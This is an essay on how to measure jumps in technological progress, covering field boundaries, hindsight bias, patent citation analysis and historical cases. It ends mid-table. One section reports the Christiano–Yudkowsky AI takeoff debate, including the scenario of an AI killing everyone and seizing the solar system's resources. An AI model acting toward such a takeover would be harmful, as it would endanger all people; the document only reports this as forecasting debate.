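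Sources also disagree about what counts as a building. Dezeen's *History of the world's tallest skyscrapers* treats Ulm Minster, a 161-metre German church, as a taller building than any skyscraper before the Singer Building. The Council on Vertical Urbanism (CVU), which ranks tall buildings, counts a structure as a building only if usable floors fill at least half its height, according to CVU's *Singer Building*. A church that is mostly steeple would probably not qualify.

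Including churches and other old buildings makes the trend very slow. If the Metropolitan Life Tower was 320 years ahead of trend, buildings had been getting taller by only about 0.04% a year. Among skyscrapers alone, the heights in the Skyscraper Museum's *All Towers* put the record at 309 feet in 1890 and 386 feet in 1899, a rise of 8.6 feet a year. The Singer Building, at 612 feet, was 17 years ahead of that trend, or slightly under ten if growth was exponential. The Metropolitan Life Tower was three or four years ahead of trend when compared only with skyscrapers.

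Someone in 1907 could have drawn this narrower boundary. New York developers had been competing for the height record since 1890, partly for the publicity, and none of them was trying to improve on earlier churches. The skyscraper trend was clearly the right one for predicting the height of the next office tower. The longer trend is more useful for judging how unusual the arrival of skyscrapers was in the history of building.

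The trend also depends on whether fallen structures still count. The spire added to Rouen Cathedral in 1876 was 307 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time. If structures that had since been damaged or lost are included, it set no record, because at 151 metres it was shorter than a cathedral from 1311.

The Great Eastern's jump of about 400 years also depends on where the field's boundary is drawn. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* had no long record of ships in general, so it measured the ship against the Royal Navy's largest warships. A passenger ship is not an obvious successor to a warship, so this comparison needs some defence.

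The defence is rather good, because the record for all ships can never be lower than the Navy's. In 1855, three years before the Great Eastern's launch, the largest ship in the world was the liner Persia. Its tonnage, an old estimate of cargo capacity, was only about 4% greater than that of the Navy's largest ship. The record for all ships therefore began at or above the Navy's and ended barely above it, so it can't have been growing much faster. AI Impacts didn't have to decide whether liners descend from warships, because the Great Eastern would be a large jump over an exponential trend whether the trend covered only Navy ships or all ships.

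A jump in a military trend may not appear in a broader or civilian one. HMS Warrior, one of the Royal Navy's first two iron-hulled armoured ships, was 77 years ahead of the trend in tonnage for the largest warships in 1860. It was not a jump among all ships, because it was about a quarter the size of the Great Eastern. AI Impacts finds that the Soviet R-7 missile of 1957 was about 500 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic. The R-7 is not included in the passenger records, although they also measure speed.

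### Crowded fields and smooth progress

People who argue about AI takeoff, the period in which AI would go from useful to far more capable than humans, disagree about boundaries in a similar way. Paul Christiano, who expects a fairly gradual takeoff, argues that when something is obviously valuable, many people try to build it in many different ways, so most progress in fields with a lot of spending is gradual on most measures. He thought AI was such a field and had seen no good reason to treat it as an exception, whereas he thought anyone could give excellent reasons for treating nuclear weapons as one.

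A critic who commented on the debate objected that whether a field counts as crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. When a small start-up beats a large company, a defender of the theory could always say that hardly anyone else was working on that particular problem. If a small group built a vastly better AI using some "Technology X", the defender could say that few people had been working on Technology X, even though many had been working on AI.

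Whether the Wright brothers' first flights were a jump depends on how the field is defined. Their longest flight on the first day was 852 feet, which was no advance on airships, so there was no jump in flight as a whole, but there was an obvious one in powered heavier-than-air flight. Christiano's theory predicts smooth progress in crowded fields and allows jumps in small ones, so it fits the case under either definition, and the case therefore can't count as evidence for it.

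Forecasters call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with a different set of comparisons. Korzekwa complained that if people may change the measure during a debate, he could answer that the first Atlantic telegraph cable cut the delay in communication more than ten-million-fold. That figure applies to a single electrical signal, but a whole message could take most of a day to send over the same cable.

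One participant replied that this dependence on boundaries was to be expected. A narrow field has few advances, so each one is noticeable, while surprises in different parts of a broad field average out. The critic accepted this but asked how to do the averaging. The atomic bomb might be a small step when averaged over all branches of military technology, even though the branch it belonged to had an enormous effect. If a few advances have most of the impact, a broad field can still progress in jumps.

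The size of that effect depends on how unequal the advances are. Suppose a field has $n$ independent parts. With ordinary variation, the fluctuations in total progress, relative to its size, shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a field a hundred times broader is ten times smoother. Now suppose instead that the chance of an advance bigger than $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. The fluctuations then shrink only as

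$$n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 1.2$, a field a hundred times broader is only about twice as smooth. Nobody in the exchange estimated $\alpha$ for technology. In AI Impacts' collection, robust jumps of a century or more accounted for 38% of the progress in trends that had at least one, which suggests considerable inequality. However, the collection over-represents trends with jumps.

### Data before the crossover

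Christiano's main reply was that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field it may go unnoticed until it overtakes the old one, but in a large field people notice earlier and invest heavily, so there are two trends to follow well before they cross. His examples included solar power, digital computers and early cars.

Christiano also said he would be surprised if an obscure technology suddenly became the best way of doing something many people care about, even something as broad as making money. This answers the critic better than the general claim about crowded fields, because it defines the field by the task. If Technology X suddenly becomes the best way of doing a task on which people were already spending billions, Christiano was wrong about that task, and nobody can defend the theory later by saying that Technology X was a small field of its own.

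He didn't always define fields so broadly. In the follow-up discussion by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he treated Go as its own field when explaining AlphaGo's success. His reason was that heavy investment in "Better Software" doesn't prevent fast progress at Go. That seems to me a reasonable description of who was working on what, but he made the point five years after AlphaGo's best-known victory.

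Christiano allowed for one kind of surprise, from large private projects that are kept secret for a while. Outsiders see a jump because only the people inside have the data. The atomic bomb was an extreme example, since a few people had good calculations five years before it exploded. Christiano thought such cases were becoming rarer.

The critic still objected that even if new ideas usually bend the curve rather than make it jump, a forecaster who extends the old line past the bend will be wrong. Progress might be predictable over the next year but not over the next decade. Christiano largely agreed about the longer period. He thought AI might well look fairly different within 20 years, though probably not within five.

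The critic also asked which stage of development matters. A technology starts as an idea, is then demonstrated, later beats the alternatives in a laboratory, and finally becomes a product. Investors may have years of warning before the last stage, but an AI could be dangerous before it becomes a product. So the crossover that Christiano expects people to see coming might be the wrong one to watch.

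### Precursors that people find afterwards

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a much more abrupt takeoff than Paul Christiano does. In their published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he predicted that however suddenly AI transformed the world, people would be able to look back and find "earlier systems which presaged the final system". For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. Yudkowsky argued that such precursors nearly always exist and often don't matter. A system can share 95% of its successor's design and have less than a tenth of its effect, as he thought was true of chimpanzees and humans.

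He is right that finding a precursor afterwards proves very little. But this doesn't refute Christiano's stronger claim, which is about how well the earlier systems perform a task, not how much of the design they share. A precursor is evidence for gradual progress only if it was already close to the old technology, or to its own successor, on a measure people were following.

Whether a technology has a precursor can depend on where the field's boundary is drawn. Yudkowsky said that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not simply slower versions of their Flyer. But in 1902 their glider covered 622 feet, farther than three of the four powered flights they made on the first day. The Flyer therefore had a very close precursor if the field is controlled flight with wings, but none that worked if the field is powered flight.

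### Naming the field first

Some of these claims could turn out to be wrong in a way that both sides would have to accept, and others could not.

| Claim | Field | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded fields progress smoothly | Unspecified | Nothing, if its defenders can redraw the field |
| Earlier systems will seem to have foreshadowed the last one | Unspecified | Almost nothing |
| An obscure approach will rarely take over a task people care about | The task | Frequent sudden takeovers in a list of tasks chosen beforehand |
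| World output will double in four years before it doubles in one | The world economy | A one-year doubling that comes first |
| It will not | The world economy | A four-year doubling that comes first |

Christiano and Yudkowsky both made predictions about whether world output would double over four years, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before it doubled in a single year. Christiano gave roughly a 30% chance that the one-year doubling would come first. Yudkowsky expected growth of around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, and was willing to count the AI's later use of the solar system's resources as the one-year doubling.

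Growth in world output is a good test because nobody can easily redraw the boundary of the world economy. However, four years of extraordinary growth would prove Yudkowsky wrong while people could still act on the news, whereas nobody would survive to check the result if he were right. He also argued that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI's abilities out of the output figures until very late, so a forecaster may need narrower tests as well.

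One participant who held a version of the gradual view suggested a test. If a new approach is going to produce the first AI that transforms the world, an outside observer should be able to tell at least three years ahead by extending the curves of the old and new approaches. This prediction could be proven wrong, provided that someone has said which curves to extend.

In late 2021, Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from relatively little play, contradicted Christiano's view, because he thought it might be ten or a hundred times more efficient than its predecessors. Another estimate put the gain at about fourfold over two years. Yudkowsky accepted that this, if correct, was an ordinary pace for software, and conceded the point to Christiano. They settled the matter amicably, but they had not agreed beforehand how large an improvement would count against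 Christiano's view, so they had to work that out once the result was in.

A fair test therefore requires the forecaster to define the field before the event, in writing. The definition should cover the task and the measure, what qualifies as an entry, which earlier results form the trend, how often to measure, and how large a jump would count against the prediction. In 1962 a forecaster could have written "any vehicle on wheels, with any engine" and then counted the jet cars without waiting for the federations to decide whether they qualified. A forecaster who wrote "wheel-driven cars" would have had to exclude the jets and admit that the forecast no longer covered the fastest cars.

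## What historians object to in tracing a technology back from the winner

Someone writing about the past already knows which technology won, while a forecaster can define a field before anyone knows. The writer can easily start from the winner, look for its ancestors and join them into a trend. Historians call this approach Whig history and have objected to it for almost a century. Some of the problems they identify affect the measured size of a jump.

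### Butterfield and the line through history

The Whigs were an English political party, and historians who sympathized with them told English history as the steady growth of liberty. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield gave "Whig" a wider meaning. He objected to historians who "praise revolutions provided they have been successful" and who end up ratifying the present.

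Butterfield, writing about religion and politics, complained that a Whig historian can draw a line from Martin Luther through a long succession of Whigs to modern liberty. The historian may then forget that the line is "merely a mental trick" and mistake it for a line of causation. Butterfield thought the modern world came out of a clash between Protestants and Catholics, and that neither side had necessarily wanted the result.

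He blamed much of this on the need to shorten the story. If historians leave out whatever has no bearing on the present, what remains will lead to the present, and they may mistake this for a discovery about how history works. Similarly, if an analyst graphs only the winner's ancestors, which short histories of neural networks tend to focus on, the line will lead to the winner, so even a smooth line is weak evidence that progress was smooth.

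Jardine (2003), in *Whigs and Stories*, points out that Butterfield accepted that science and technology had advanced, but doubted that they had done so in a straight line. He thought nobody could understand how they advanced without studying the mistakes and blind alleys. The earliest use of "Whig" in this sense that Jardine found among historians of science was at a 1961 conference, where the social historian Peter Laslett warned against reading history backwards. By the mid-1970s, historians of science were routinely using the word as an insult.

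John Staudenmaier made a similar case about technology in *Technology's Storytellers* (1985), a study of articles in the field's main journal. A page of reading notes, *The Whig Interpretation of History*, quotes his attack on the economist Robert Heilbroner, who had written that the technical conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". Staudenmaier answered that a design embodies the values, interests and sometimes the stupidity of the people who chose it, so nobody can understand it apart from those influences. Historians call this approach contextualism. Cowan (2024), in *Does the History of Technology Have a Paradigm?*, thinks it has been the field's normal approach for at least fifty years.

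In his 1967 essay, Heilbroner offered the absence of technological leaps as evidence that technology could develop along only one path. But someone who believes in a single path will look for intermediate steps to fill in any apparent leaps.

The philosopher Arthur Danto found a related problem in the sentences historians write. In the 1960s he imagined an Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything that happens as it happens and writes it down instantly. The chronicler could describe every event in Bohemia in 1618 but could not write then that the Thirty Years War had begun, or write in 270 BC that Aristarchus had anticipated Copernicus. Danto called such statements *narrative sentences* because they describe one event by referring to a later one.

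A statement that one machine was the forerunner of another, or an early step toward it, is a narrative sentence, because no one could have known it at the time. People could have known that an aircraft was the fastest so far, so that statement is not a narrative sentence.

For an analyst, these objections amount to three problems with a trend line. It leaves out the losing technologies' performance, it measures progress by the winner's standard, and it points in a direction nobody was following. The first two problems can change the computed jump, while the third usually affects only what people may conclude from it.

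### When the losers are missing

Most losing technologies don't affect the envelope, because they never held the record. Leaving out those that did can make the measured jump much larger or smaller. Suppose the winner's ancestors stood at 0 in year 0 and 100 in year 100, and the winner reached 150 in year 110.

| Losing technology added to the record | Earlier rate | Winner's jump |
|---|---|---|
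| None | 1 a year | 40 years |
| One that never held the record | 1 a year | 40 years |
| One that stood at 120 in year 100 | 1.2 a year | 15 years |
| One that already stood at 50 in year 0 | 0.5 a year | 90 years |

Including a strong rival from just before the winner in the past trend makes the jump smaller, because the winner improved less on the previous best. If the strong rival comes from the start of the trend instead, the jump is larger, because progress after that point must have been slower.

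In *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton discusses the X-43A, an unmanned aircraft that NASA flew at nearly seven times the speed of sound for about ten seconds in March 2004. One newspaper called the hundred years since the Wright brothers "a century's steady advance". But between 1959 and 1968, twelve pilots had flown the X-15 rocket aircraft, which reached 6.7 times the speed of sound. Edgerton suggests that the story could have been about a 1950s aeroplane launching a machine slightly faster than the ones pilots flew in the 1960s.

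The X-15 is missing from the official airspeed records because it took off under the wing of a B-52 bomber. The official series ends in 1976 with the SR-71 Blackbird, at about Mach 3.3. Measured against a straight-line trend from the Wright brothers to the Blackbird, the X-43A was about 50 years ahead. If the X-15 is included, the X-43A's gain equalled about one year of earlier progress but took more than 36 years to arrive, so it was some 35 years late. An exponential trend shows no jump in either case. The X-43A also took off under a B-52, one of those that had carried the X-15, so anyone who counts the X-43A should count the X-15 too.

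Edgerton's larger complaint is that histories of technology follow invention and ignore what people were using. Early in the twentieth century, petrol cars were briefly less common in the United States than either steam or electric cars, and electric cars dominated in Chicago. About a fifth of Berlin's motor taxis were electric between 1907 and 1918. These figures don't affect a trend in speed, but they would affect a trend in something like the cost of a taxi ride, because leaving out electric cabs could misstate the cost that petrol cabs had to beat.

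Edgerton also objects to judging a technology as if people would otherwise have had nothing. The economic historian Robert Fogel compared American railways with the canals and wagons that people could have used instead. He roughly calculated that railways raised national output in 1890 by less than 5%. Without railways, as Edgerton puts it, Americans would have had to wait until 1891 or 1892 for the output they had in 1890.

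That is a tiny jump when measured in years, although a train was many times faster than a canal boat. It measures something different from the formula for $D$, because Fogel compared the real America with an imagined one without railways, not with a recorded trend. Fogel's comparison is better for judging how much railways mattered to the economy, but it is much harder to check.

### Failures and the base rate

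Leaving out failures can distort a count of jumps even if every jump in it is correct. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Coopersmith says failure is a normal part of how technologies develop. This includes poor performance, bad economics and late delivery as well as machines that don't work at all. Coopersmith thinks historians have made technological change look simpler than it is by concentrating on successes.

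Suppose engineers try 200 new approaches. Ten of these set records, and three of the records are large jumps. An analyst who studies only the record holders finds large jumps in 30% of cases, while an investor who funded all 200 approaches would have seen large jumps in 1.5%. Both figures are correct, but the first is the share of records that were large jumps, and the second is the chance that a particular new idea will break a record by a wide margin.

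AI Impacts' frequencies are about trends, so leaving out failed inventions doesn't make them wrong. But people could easily misuse them to judge a particular research programme, which would require a sample that includes failures, like the one Danneels proposed.

### The bicycle

In 1984, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to argue that the winning design was not simply the best one. In their account, the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s was a good machine for the people who bought it, mainly athletic young men who wanted to go fast and show off, even though its huge front wheel now makes it look like a silly detour on the way to the modern bicycle. The same bicycle was a dangerous failure for older men, who worried about falling over the handlebars, and for women, who could hardly ride one in the clothes they were expected to wear.

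A bigger wheel made a faster bicycle because the pedals turned the wheel directly. Each turn of the pedals moved the rider forward by one circumference, which was nearly 16 feet for a wheel 60 inches across. Someone in the 1870s could have plotted wheel size as a measure of progress, with the length of the rider's legs as the limit.

The chain removed that limit. A 30-inch wheel that turns twice for each turn of the pedals covers the same distance as a 60-inch wheel that turns once, and the rider can sit near the ground. Harry Lawson designed a chain-driven "safety" bicycle in 1879, but it sold badly, and John Kemp Starley's Rover of 1885 was much more successful. An analyst who still tracked wheel size would have recorded a sharp drop in it.

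Pinch and Bijker found the same disagreement over the air-filled tyre, which John Boyd Dunlop introduced in 1888. Dunlop meant it to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists didn't regard as much of a problem, and many people thought it looked ridiculous. Racers accepted it as a way to go faster after riders with air tyres started winning races.

Whether there was a jump can depend on the measure chosen. The safety bicycle was better for cautious riders from the start, but it was not clearly better for racing until it had good chains and air tyres. An analyst can plot racing speeds because racers kept records, but nobody seems to have kept a comparable series of falls per thousand miles or of the share of adults able to ride. If such a series existed, the arrival of the safety might appear in it as the biggest jump in the history of the bicycle.

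Nick Clayton, a historian of cycling, argued in 2002 that Pinch and Bijker's history of the bicycle relied on poor secondary sources and got important details wrong. His criticism weakens the bicycle as evidence that social groups determine which design wins. But the point about measures requires only that people at the time wanted different things from a bicycle, which they plainly did.

### Landing gear

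Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, studied the case of Jack Northrop, an excellent American designer who was still fitting fixed wheels in the early 1930s while some competitors were retracting theirs. Wheels are useless in flight and slow the aircraft down when exposed, so retracting them seems obviously right, and a designer who kept them fixed looks backward.

Northrop enclosed the wheels and struts in streamlined casings known as trousers, which removed much of the drag without the weight, cost and possible breakdowns of a retracting mechanism. Whether trousers or retractable wheels were better depended on speed. Drag rises with the square of speed, so the same wheels produce four times as much drag at 300 miles an hour as at 150, while the weight of a retracting mechanism stays the same. The choice was close at the speeds of 1930, but retractable wheels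 were clearly better at those of 1940.

Retraction was therefore bound to win if aircraft kept getting much faster. Vincenti argued that designers at the time could not be sure of this, so they tried several arrangements and found out which worked. In January 1936 Howard Hughes set a record for crossing the United States in a Northrop Gamma with fixed wheels. A year later he beat it by about two hours in an aircraft with retractable wheels.

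Vincenti's case differs from the bicycle because the physics did favour one design as speeds rose. Even so, an outcome can be close to inevitable without anyone being able to see it coming. Whether designers expected retractable landing gear to win hardly matters for the airspeed trend, since the recorded speeds are the same either way. It does matter for a simulated prediction, because an observer in 1932 who treated Northrop's aircraft as relics and left them out of the trend would have been using knowledge from 1940.

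Seaplane floats, another kind of fixed gear, do change the numbers. From 1927 until 1939 the fastest aircraft in the world were racing seaplanes, which flew with two large floats fixed beneath them. They could use a long stretch of water to take off, so designers gave them small wings suited to high speed. Governments paid for them to win the Schneider Trophy, an international race. Later aircraft mostly took off from land, so a history that starts from the modern fighter can easily skip the seaplanes.

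In March 1939 a German landplane with retractable wheels, the Heinkel He 100, reached 464 miles an hour. Airspeed records had been rising by about 14 miles an hour a year.

| Earlier record | Speed | Heinkel's position |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest landplane, November 1937 | 380 mph | Between four and five years ahead |
| Fastest aircraft of any kind, October 1934 | 441 mph | Nearly three years behind |

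Neither figure comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but the Heinkel looks like a leap compared with the aircraft that resemble it and like slightly disappointing progress compared with a seaplane from five years earlier.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by sending a courier. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate privately even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send from the beginning. It is one of the better candidates for a jump in the history of ideas, and popular histories give it a tidy lineage. According to a timeline published by the financial news outlet Blockworks (2025), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman devised it in 1976 by building on the work of Ralph Merkle.

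Merkle did have a solution first. In the autumn of 1974, as an undergraduate at Berkeley, he devised a scheme based on puzzles. *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels* (Merkle, 2002) reproduces early drafts of it. One person makes $N$ puzzles, each of which takes $N$ units of work to solve, and sends them all. The other person picks one at random, solves it to find a label and a secret, and announces the label. The sender looks up the label, and both now know the secret. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle holds that label and may have to solve all of them, which takes $N^2$ units of work. If $N$ is a million, the two people each do about a million units of work and the eavesdropper up to a trillion.

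Hardly anyone understood Merkle's idea. His instructor preferred his other proposal, on data compression, so Merkle dropped the course. In October 1975 a journal rejected his paper on the advice of a referee who found it outside the mainstream of cryptography. The editor was also bothered that it cited no earlier literature, but Merkle said there was none to cite. After several more rounds, a referee decided that the idea was simple and the paper should be much shorter, and it came out in 1978.

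Diffie had not read any of this when he had his own idea. In a 1992 conversation, published as *Interview with Whitfield Diffie* (Furger, 2002), he recalled hearing from a student, Peter Blatman, that somebody named Merkle was working on secure communication between strangers. Diffie had thought about the problem for years. "I was convinced you couldn't do it," he said, and he convinced Blatman too. But he returned to the problem and, in about May 1975, saw how it might work. Merkle learned of Diffie and Hellman only in February 1976, when he came across one of their early papers and sent them his own.

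So the family tree is wrong about the central idea, although Diffie says Merkle played a critical role by believing that the problem had a solution. It is more accurate about the method now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which Hellman worked out later. Hellman told *Communications of the ACM* that this method belongs to a type of system Merkle had conceived, and that it should carry Merkle's name too. Prize committees have also disagreed about the ancestry. The blog post *a matter of agreement* (2016) discusses how the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, went to Diffie and Hellman without Merkle, though earlier committees had included him.

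Diffie's notebooks contain an even earlier ancestor. At a seminar in the summer of 1974, people explained one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, to his friend Bill Mann. Mann misunderstood and described a function that is hard to reverse unless you know a secret. This is now called a trapdoor one-way function, and it is central to public-key cryptography. Diffie wrote it down, but nobody could see how to build one or what it would be for, and they forgot about it until he found the note years later.

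Diffie said that, in some sense, they had discovered public-key cryptography that day without understanding it. Danto's chronicler could not have written such a sentence. Hellman made a similar remark in an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2011), saying that the step from their work on ciphers with hidden weaknesses to public-key cryptography is very small "in hindsight".

Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had developed public-key encryption before any of them. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle, Clifford Cocks found a practical system in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a version of key exchange soon afterwards. The agency kept the work secret until 1997. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British didn't see public-key encryption as a way to manage keys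 and never thought of digital signatures. Schneier seems to be wrong about the keys, since Ellis's account begins with the armed forces' trouble managing large numbers of them.

These disputes about influence don't affect the computed jump. A natural measure is the eavesdropper's work divided by the work of the two people communicating. On that measure, Merkle's puzzles count in 1974 even if nobody read them, just as an aircraft's speed counts even if no later designer copied the aircraft. Before 1970 the measure was flat, because nobody had a method that put the eavesdropper at a disadvantage. The old rate of progress was zero, so the formula for $D$ divides by zero. Calling the jump infinite would mean only that people could now do something they previously could not.

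Secrecy matters to a simulated prediction. A cryptographer outside government in 1975 could not have used the British work, and could have used Merkle's only if they were among the few who had seen it. Diffie, who knew the problem as well as almost anyone, would have thought a solution unlikely until shortly before he found one.

However, a technology can be nearly due even if its ancestry is later traced wrongly, and the real history gives some support to Heilbroner. He also cited simultaneous invention as evidence for a single avenue of advance, and Merkle, Diffie and the British all reached much the same idea within about five years, mostly without knowing of one another. Diffie thought somebody else would soon have found it if he hadn't.

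### In defence of some hindsight

In his best-known sentence, which opens the blog post *Herbert Butterfield and the Whig Interpretation of History* (2015), Butterfield calls studying the past with one eye on the present "the source of all sins and sophistries in history". Taken literally, this would rule out studying jumps, since nobody knows that a change was a jump until afterwards.

Jardine thinks a complete ban would paralyse historians. They could not use modern medicine to work out what disease somebody died of, or explain a change by picking out the earlier conditions that led to it. Rupert Hall, a historian of science, had gone further in his 1983 essay "On Whiggism", arguing that historians of science can't avoid some Whiggism. Later writers on the subject, such as David Hull and Stephen Brush, have tended to allow a certain amount of it, according to a survey by Iseda, in *Is Whig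 history inadmissible?*

The physicist Steven Weinberg defended hindsight more boldly in *The New York Review of Books*. He argued that later events proved Copernicus right about the solar system, whereas nobody can say they proved Luther right against the Pope. This argument applies only partly to technology, because machines such as the safety bicycle and the high-wheeler are not true or false. It works better for claims that engineers made about their machines, such as whether a gas turbine could ever be light enough to fly.

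Dasgupta (2021), in *Whiggism, creativity and the historiography of technoscience*, draws on the history of computing to defend a Whiggish reading of technology on the grounds that inventing is creative work. It is hard to see how anyone could call an invention original without comparing it with what came before and after. Anthony Hyman, in *Whiggism in the History of Science*, thinks the question of Whiggism is especially pressing in the case of Charles Babbage, the Victorian mathematician who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, but never finished it. A reader can reasonably admire the design as creative work, but it doesn't belong on a graph of computing speed, because the machine never computed anything.

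An analyst of jumps has a simpler defence, which is that the record for a physical quantity is the same whoever tells the story. Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic at 106 knots whether or not aircraft are seen as the successors to steamships. A series of record speeds doesn't imply that one vehicle caused the next, so Butterfield's complaint about imaginary lines of causation doesn't apply to it. This defence is good when the trend is used as a description, but weaker when somebody extends the trend into the future, because that assumes that whatever produced the earlier progress will continue, which is a claim about causes.

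Someone also has to decide which machines may enter the record, as officials did with jet cars. In July 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure rode 45 kilometres in an hour on a recumbent bicycle, on which the rider lies back with the pedals in front, and beat a record set in 1914. The following year the international cycling union ruled that recumbents were not bicycles for record purposes, and few manufacturers made them for decades. In 2022 Filippo Ganna set an official hour record of 56.8 kilometres. Francesco Russo, also powered only by his legs, had ridden 92.4 kilometres in an hour in a streamlined recumbent six years earlier.

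## Fixing a lineage without using the outcome

An analyst measuring progress in human-powered speed could set aside the cycling union's ruling, list every machine that people were racing in 1933, including recumbents, and only then look up who won. The same approach applies to other technologies, though it takes more work than copying a list of records and often gives a less striking answer.

### Six steps and what they cost

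1. Fix a date of judgement and ignore everything after it, including the old technology's later progress. This leaves a shorter trend, often with an unclear shape. Picking a date just before a famous invention also uses hindsight, so anyone who wants a base rate should judge at regular intervals, such as every ten years. Most of the work will then go into decades when nothing dramatic followed.
2. Define the job by what it does for people, in words that someone at that date would have used. This leaves out new uses that the winner later created.
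3. List every technology that was doing the job or trying to, using encyclopedias, trade catalogues, patents and newspapers from the time. This can take weeks in an archive, and the list will still lack secret projects.
4. Record how well each technology performed, including the bad ones. There will be gaps, because people seldom keep careful figures for machines that lose.
5. Choose the trend rule before calculating anything. It should settle the shape of the curve, how far back it goes and how many fast readings start a new trend. The rule will sometimes fit badly, and the analyst has to leave it alone.
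6. Calculate the jump against each predecessor and report the whole range. This gives up the single striking number that people like to quote.

AI Impacts has sensible conventions for patchy data. It doesn't test a point for a jump if there are fewer than two earlier points, or if it suspects that earlier records are missing. When researchers know only that a measure improved sometime between 2010 and 2015, they date the improvement to 2015. If it came in 2011, that jump will look four years too small and the next one about four years too big, which could change whether a jump near the ten-year threshold passes it.

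The Atlantic flight of 1919 shows how the steps work. Suppose the date of judgement is 1 June, two weeks before Alcock and Brown took off, and the job is to carry a person across the ocean quickly. Liners were the established technology. The British were preparing an airship, the R34, which crossed in July. An American flying boat, the NC-4, had already crossed in May, flying from Newfoundland to Portugal with stops in the Azores. The crossing took nearly eleven days, more than twice as long as a fast liner, so a list of record times would leave it out.

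| Predecessor | Trend rule | Jump in June 1919 |
|---|---|---|
| Liners | Straight line | 351 years |
| Liners | Exponential | about 100 years |
| Aircraft | Official airspeed record | none |

The last row is zero because a French racing aeroplane had reached 110 knots in 1913, and Alcock and Brown averaged 106. The range from zero to 351 years shows that the answer depends on the choice of predecessor here. In other cases the choice hardly matters. The Gloster Meteor of 1945 was at most four years ahead of earlier aircraft, and the atomic bomb was thousands of years ahead of any reasonable curve through the explosives then in use. An analyst counting jumps could include a case only if every predecessor on the list gives a jump of at least ten years, and report cases like the Atlantic flight separately.

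These steps still need judgement, particularly in defining the job and listing the rivals. Researchers have tried to replace some of that judgement with a fixed classification, patent citations and automatic forecasts.

### Sorting technologies by what they do

*A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) classifies technologies by what they work on (matter, energy or information) and what they do to it (transform, transport, store, exchange or control it). A blast furnace transforms matter, a battery stores energy and a telephone transports information. An analyst can classify a new kind of battery as energy storage without knowing whether it will succeed.

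Koh and Magee tried the scheme on information technology in 2006 and later extended it to energy. They measured performance as an output divided by something scarce, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram, and gathered data spanning a century or more where they could. Across 14 measures, they found roughly exponential progress, at 19–37% a year for information and 3–13% for energy. They reported an "absence of capability discontinuities", even when one technology displaced another.

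That finding depends partly on what Koh and Magee left out. Their energy series exclude explosives, nuclear reactions and stored fuel. The best battery in their data held 190 watt-hours per kilogram, while animal fat holds about 10,000. If they had counted fuel, it would have held the record for stored energy from the start, far ahead of any battery. They had reasons for the exclusions, such as the difficulty of getting useful work from an explosion. But we can't estimate how often something like nuclear energy turns up from a sample that excludes nuclear energy.

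One of the remaining series may contain a large jump anyway. Koh and Magee measured the transport of energy by multiplying the power carried by the distance. By their estimate, electrical lines in 1890 were already perhaps a hundred times as capable as ropes, belts and shafts. They put progress in mechanical transport at 0.7% a year, so a hundredfold gain would have taken more than 600 years. Amaya and Magee (2008), in *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport*, give about 1.2% for the old rate, which would shorten that to nearly 400 years. Koh and Magee allow in a footnote for "perhaps a modest capability discontinuity". A hundredfold step looks modest on a chart where electricity ends up a hundred million times ahead, though the nineteenth-century data are too sparse to show when electrical transport first matched mechanical transport.

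Hindsight also affects the categories. Some of Koh and Magee's information series begin in the nineteenth century, but engineers had no common unit for the contents of a telegram and a book until Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. Amaya and Magee had to convert the wireless telegraph's words per minute into bits. People group these machines together today largely because digital computers came to handle everything they did.

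Amaya and Magee's series for wireless data shows how the choice of category can depend on which technology later succeeded. The highest data rate grew about 5% a year from 1895 to 1979 and 51% a year afterwards, when cellular networks arrived. On their fitted line, the best rate in 1979 was about a fifth of a kilobit a second. Microwave relays were by then carrying thousands of telephone calls at once between cities, so the series evidently leaves them out. It follows the predecessors of the mobile phone, which makes sense in a paper about the mobile internet, but a telephone engineer in 1979 would hardly have defined the category that way.

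After the category is settled, the shape of the trend still has to be chosen. Koh and Magee fitted exponentials, but Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six long series of the same kind in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011) and rejected a constant growth rate in all of them. The data were consistent with accelerating growth, in which case extending an exponential would have predicted too little growth.

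### Following the citations

Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so citations might reveal a lineage without anyone having to choose it. *Main path analysis*, which Hummon and Doreian introduced in 1989 with research papers on DNA, looks for the citations that connect the most work. One version gives each citation a *search-path count*, the number of routes from the earliest patents to the latest that pass through it. If a later patent $v$ cites an earlier patent $u$, the count is

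$$\text{SPC}(u,v) = N_{\text{in}}(u) \times N_{\text{out}}(v)$$

where $N_{\text{in}}(u)$ is the number of routes from the earliest patents to $u$, and $N_{\text{out}}(v)$ is the number from $v$ to the latest ones.

Suppose a field begins with patent A. B and C cite A, D cites B, E cites B and C, and F cites D and E. Three routes lead from A to F. Some years later, patents G and H also cite C.

| Link | Count with patents A to F | Count after G and H |
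|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 2 |
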